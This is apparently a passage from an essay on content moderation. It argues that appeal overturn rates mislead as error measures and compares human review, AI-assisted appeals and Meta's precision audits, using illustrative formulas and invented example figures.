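Platforms and dispute bodies can count how often appeals succeed, but that share is not the system's error rate. In 2022, The Verge reported on a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man, which someone had added to Meta's database of forbidden images. Meta's software then flagged the cartoon whenever a user posted it. The Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed and that 98% of the appeals had succeeded. Because one mistaken database entry had produced all of these successful appeals, the 98% doesn't measure what share of Meta's removals were wrong.

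More generally, the share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals and who reviews the cases. If reviewers never reopen a case that the platform decided correctly, then

Overturn rate = *e* × *w* × *c* ÷ [*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*]

where *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *w* is the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, *r* is the share of rightly treated users who appeal, and *c* is the chance that a reviewer corrects a mistake. The table applies this to an invented platform that removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them by mistake.

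| Notices and reviewers | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against right removals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific notices, perfect reviewers | 270 | 455 | 270 | 37% |
| Vague notices, perfect reviewers | 90 | 455 | 90 | 17% |
| Specific notices, same classifier decides again | 270 | 455 | 0 | 0% |

The error rate is 9% in every row. In the second row, the platform has more than halved its overturn rate just by discouraging people with good cases from appealing. In the last row, it could report that no appeal had ever shown it to be wrong.

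Overturn rates from the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies must be interpreted even more carefully. Meta fails to respond to 98% of the ban cases that one independent body raises on behalf of EU users, according to Feedbagel's *Meta fails to respond to 98% of EU user ban appeals*, a summary of a BBC report. If a body decided all of those cases for the user by default, as Appeals Centre Europe does when a platform doesn't send it the content, it would report an overturn rate of at least 98%, even if every ban had been correct. That rate would be strong evidence that Meta doesn't cooperate with the body, but would provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of its classifiers.

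### Whether a human reviewer would notice the mistake

EFF responds to these problems by asking for more human involvement. In July 2026, it published eight recommendations. The first is that automation should help human moderators instead of replacing them. EFF also says that companies should disclose when and how they use automation, and that users should be able to appeal and provide context, with human moderators deciding the appeals promptly. It wants regular audits for bias, checks on outside vendors and public assessments of the effect on human rights. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate designs that favour particular expression.

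None of the eight explicitly requires a true and specific reason for each decision. But a right to provide context is much less useful without such a reason, as the sister's appeal about the post office shows.

The Oversight Board is more open to AI in appeals. It objects to running a case through the same automated process again, "expecting different results with the same inputs", but thinks AI could help if it considers what the user has written. It would prioritize human review in borderline cases, and particularly where one violation is enough to close an account. A language model that reads the sister's explanation and checks the dates of the photographs might well do better than a tired moderator who sees only the match.

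Human review helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the system. Suppose a platform closes 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. A reviewer who misjudges one case in ten, independently of the classifier, would reopen 450 of the 500 and leave 50 innocent users banned. If the classifier's explanations are convincing enough that the reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong bans, 300 innocent users stay banned. If the same classifier decides the appeals from the same information, all 500 stay banned. The independent reviewer would also wrongly reopen 950 of the 9,500 accounts that deserved to be closed, and an advocate of accurate outcomes would want to count those errors too.

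Some evidence suggests that explanations could have this effect on reviewers. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, a highly accurate classifier's mistakes misled people more often when they saw the real reasons for its decisions than when they saw none. The officials at the benefit hearings Citron describes also tended to trust the computer.

This evidence is indirect, because the participants in Papenmeier's experiment were not professional moderators and no banned user argued back. In an appeal, the reviewer can also read the user's side, which may work like the two-sided explanations that misled people least in the study of false trust. But if the notice gave a false reason for the ban, the user will respond to that reason, and the reviewer will read a persuasive case for the ban alongside a rebuttal that doesn't address it.

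A platform could reduce this risk by having the reviewer read the post and the appeal and record a provisional decision before seeing the classifier's explanation. The reviewer would then check each factual claim in the explanation against the account. This takes longer than an ordinary review, but the platform could reserve it for permanent bans.

### Counting mistakes without explaining them

Someone who holds the outcome view could reply that appeals are a poor way to find mistakes, because they depend on how much energy users have and how well they argue. A platform could instead have people check a random sample of its decisions, which would also count mistakes that nobody appealed.

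Meta already checks removed posts for mistakes. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers examine a sample of the content it has acted on and decide whether each item broke the rules. Two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta reports the resulting precision with a 95% confidence range.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026, which means that about one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta emphasises that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and even 0.05% of 200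 billion would be 100 million wrongful removals in three months.

One overall percentage can hide a weak category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company deals with this when it estimates the number of wrongful removals. It measures precision separately for each type of harm and adds up the results:

Wrongful removals = sum over all harms of [removals for that harm × (1 − precision for that harm)]

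Suppose Meta removes 300 million items as spam with 92% precision and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. The volumes are roughly in line with Meta's description, but the precision figures are invented. Meta would make 24 million mistakes about spam and 2.4 million about violence. Overall precision would be 91.4%, and anyone who applied that figure to the violence category would expect only about 690,000 mistakes there.

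An audit can also miss errors concentrated in one language. EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. A random audit would reveal such a problem only if Meta sampled enough Arabic posts and reported their error rate separately.

Audits are particularly useful for detecting sudden failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. No single user could have learned of the increase from a notice, even a truthful one.

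Audits work less well when the auditors tend to make the same mistakes as the system. Meta says that a measured rise in several kinds of violating content was largely due to changes in reviewers' training, which altered how they labelled samples. Measured rates can therefore change even when the content itself has not. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that AI misreads posts in the same way as the AI that enforces the rules, their shared mistakes will not appear in the figures.

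Appeals and audits find different mistakes:

| Mistake | Appeals | Sampling removals | Sampling all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrongful removal | Can correct it, if the user can answer the reason | Counts it, but corrects it only if it is in the sample | Rarely finds it, because removals are rare |
| A sudden rise in wrongful removals | Slow and uneven signs | Yes | Only with a very large sample |
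| A violation the system missed | No, though the person it harms may report it | No | Yes |
| A correct removal with a false reason | Only if the user disputes the reason | Only if auditors also read the notice | Rarely, and only if auditors read the notice |

Under Meta's published method, reviewers check the posts but not the notices. If they checked both, the same sample would also produce a hidden-error rate. Reddit's proposed gate on automation could use that rate to let a system act alone only where both its labels and its reasons passed.

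An audit can estimate how many mistakes were made without finding most of them, though, and this matters most for bans. Suppose 2% of the 635,000 accounts that Meta removed in the child-safety action, or 12,700, were removed wrongly. An audit of 1,000 removals would find about 20 of these mistakes and estimate the total at between about 7,000 and 18,000. Meta could restore those 20 accounts, and if they shared a cause, such as one harmless picture in a database of forbidden images, it could also find many of the others. But if each had been banned for a different reason, the owners of the rest would still have to appeal.

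Even the estimate could be too low. If the auditors had drawn the sister's account, they would have seen the same photograph in her listing and the 14 fraudulent ones, and would probably have recorded the ban as correct because only she had the original file. A platform could avoid this by telling the users in its sample exactly what it had relied on and asking for their side before the auditors decide. For a sample of 1,000 accounts, it would have to write 1,000 specific and truthful explanations rather than 635,000.
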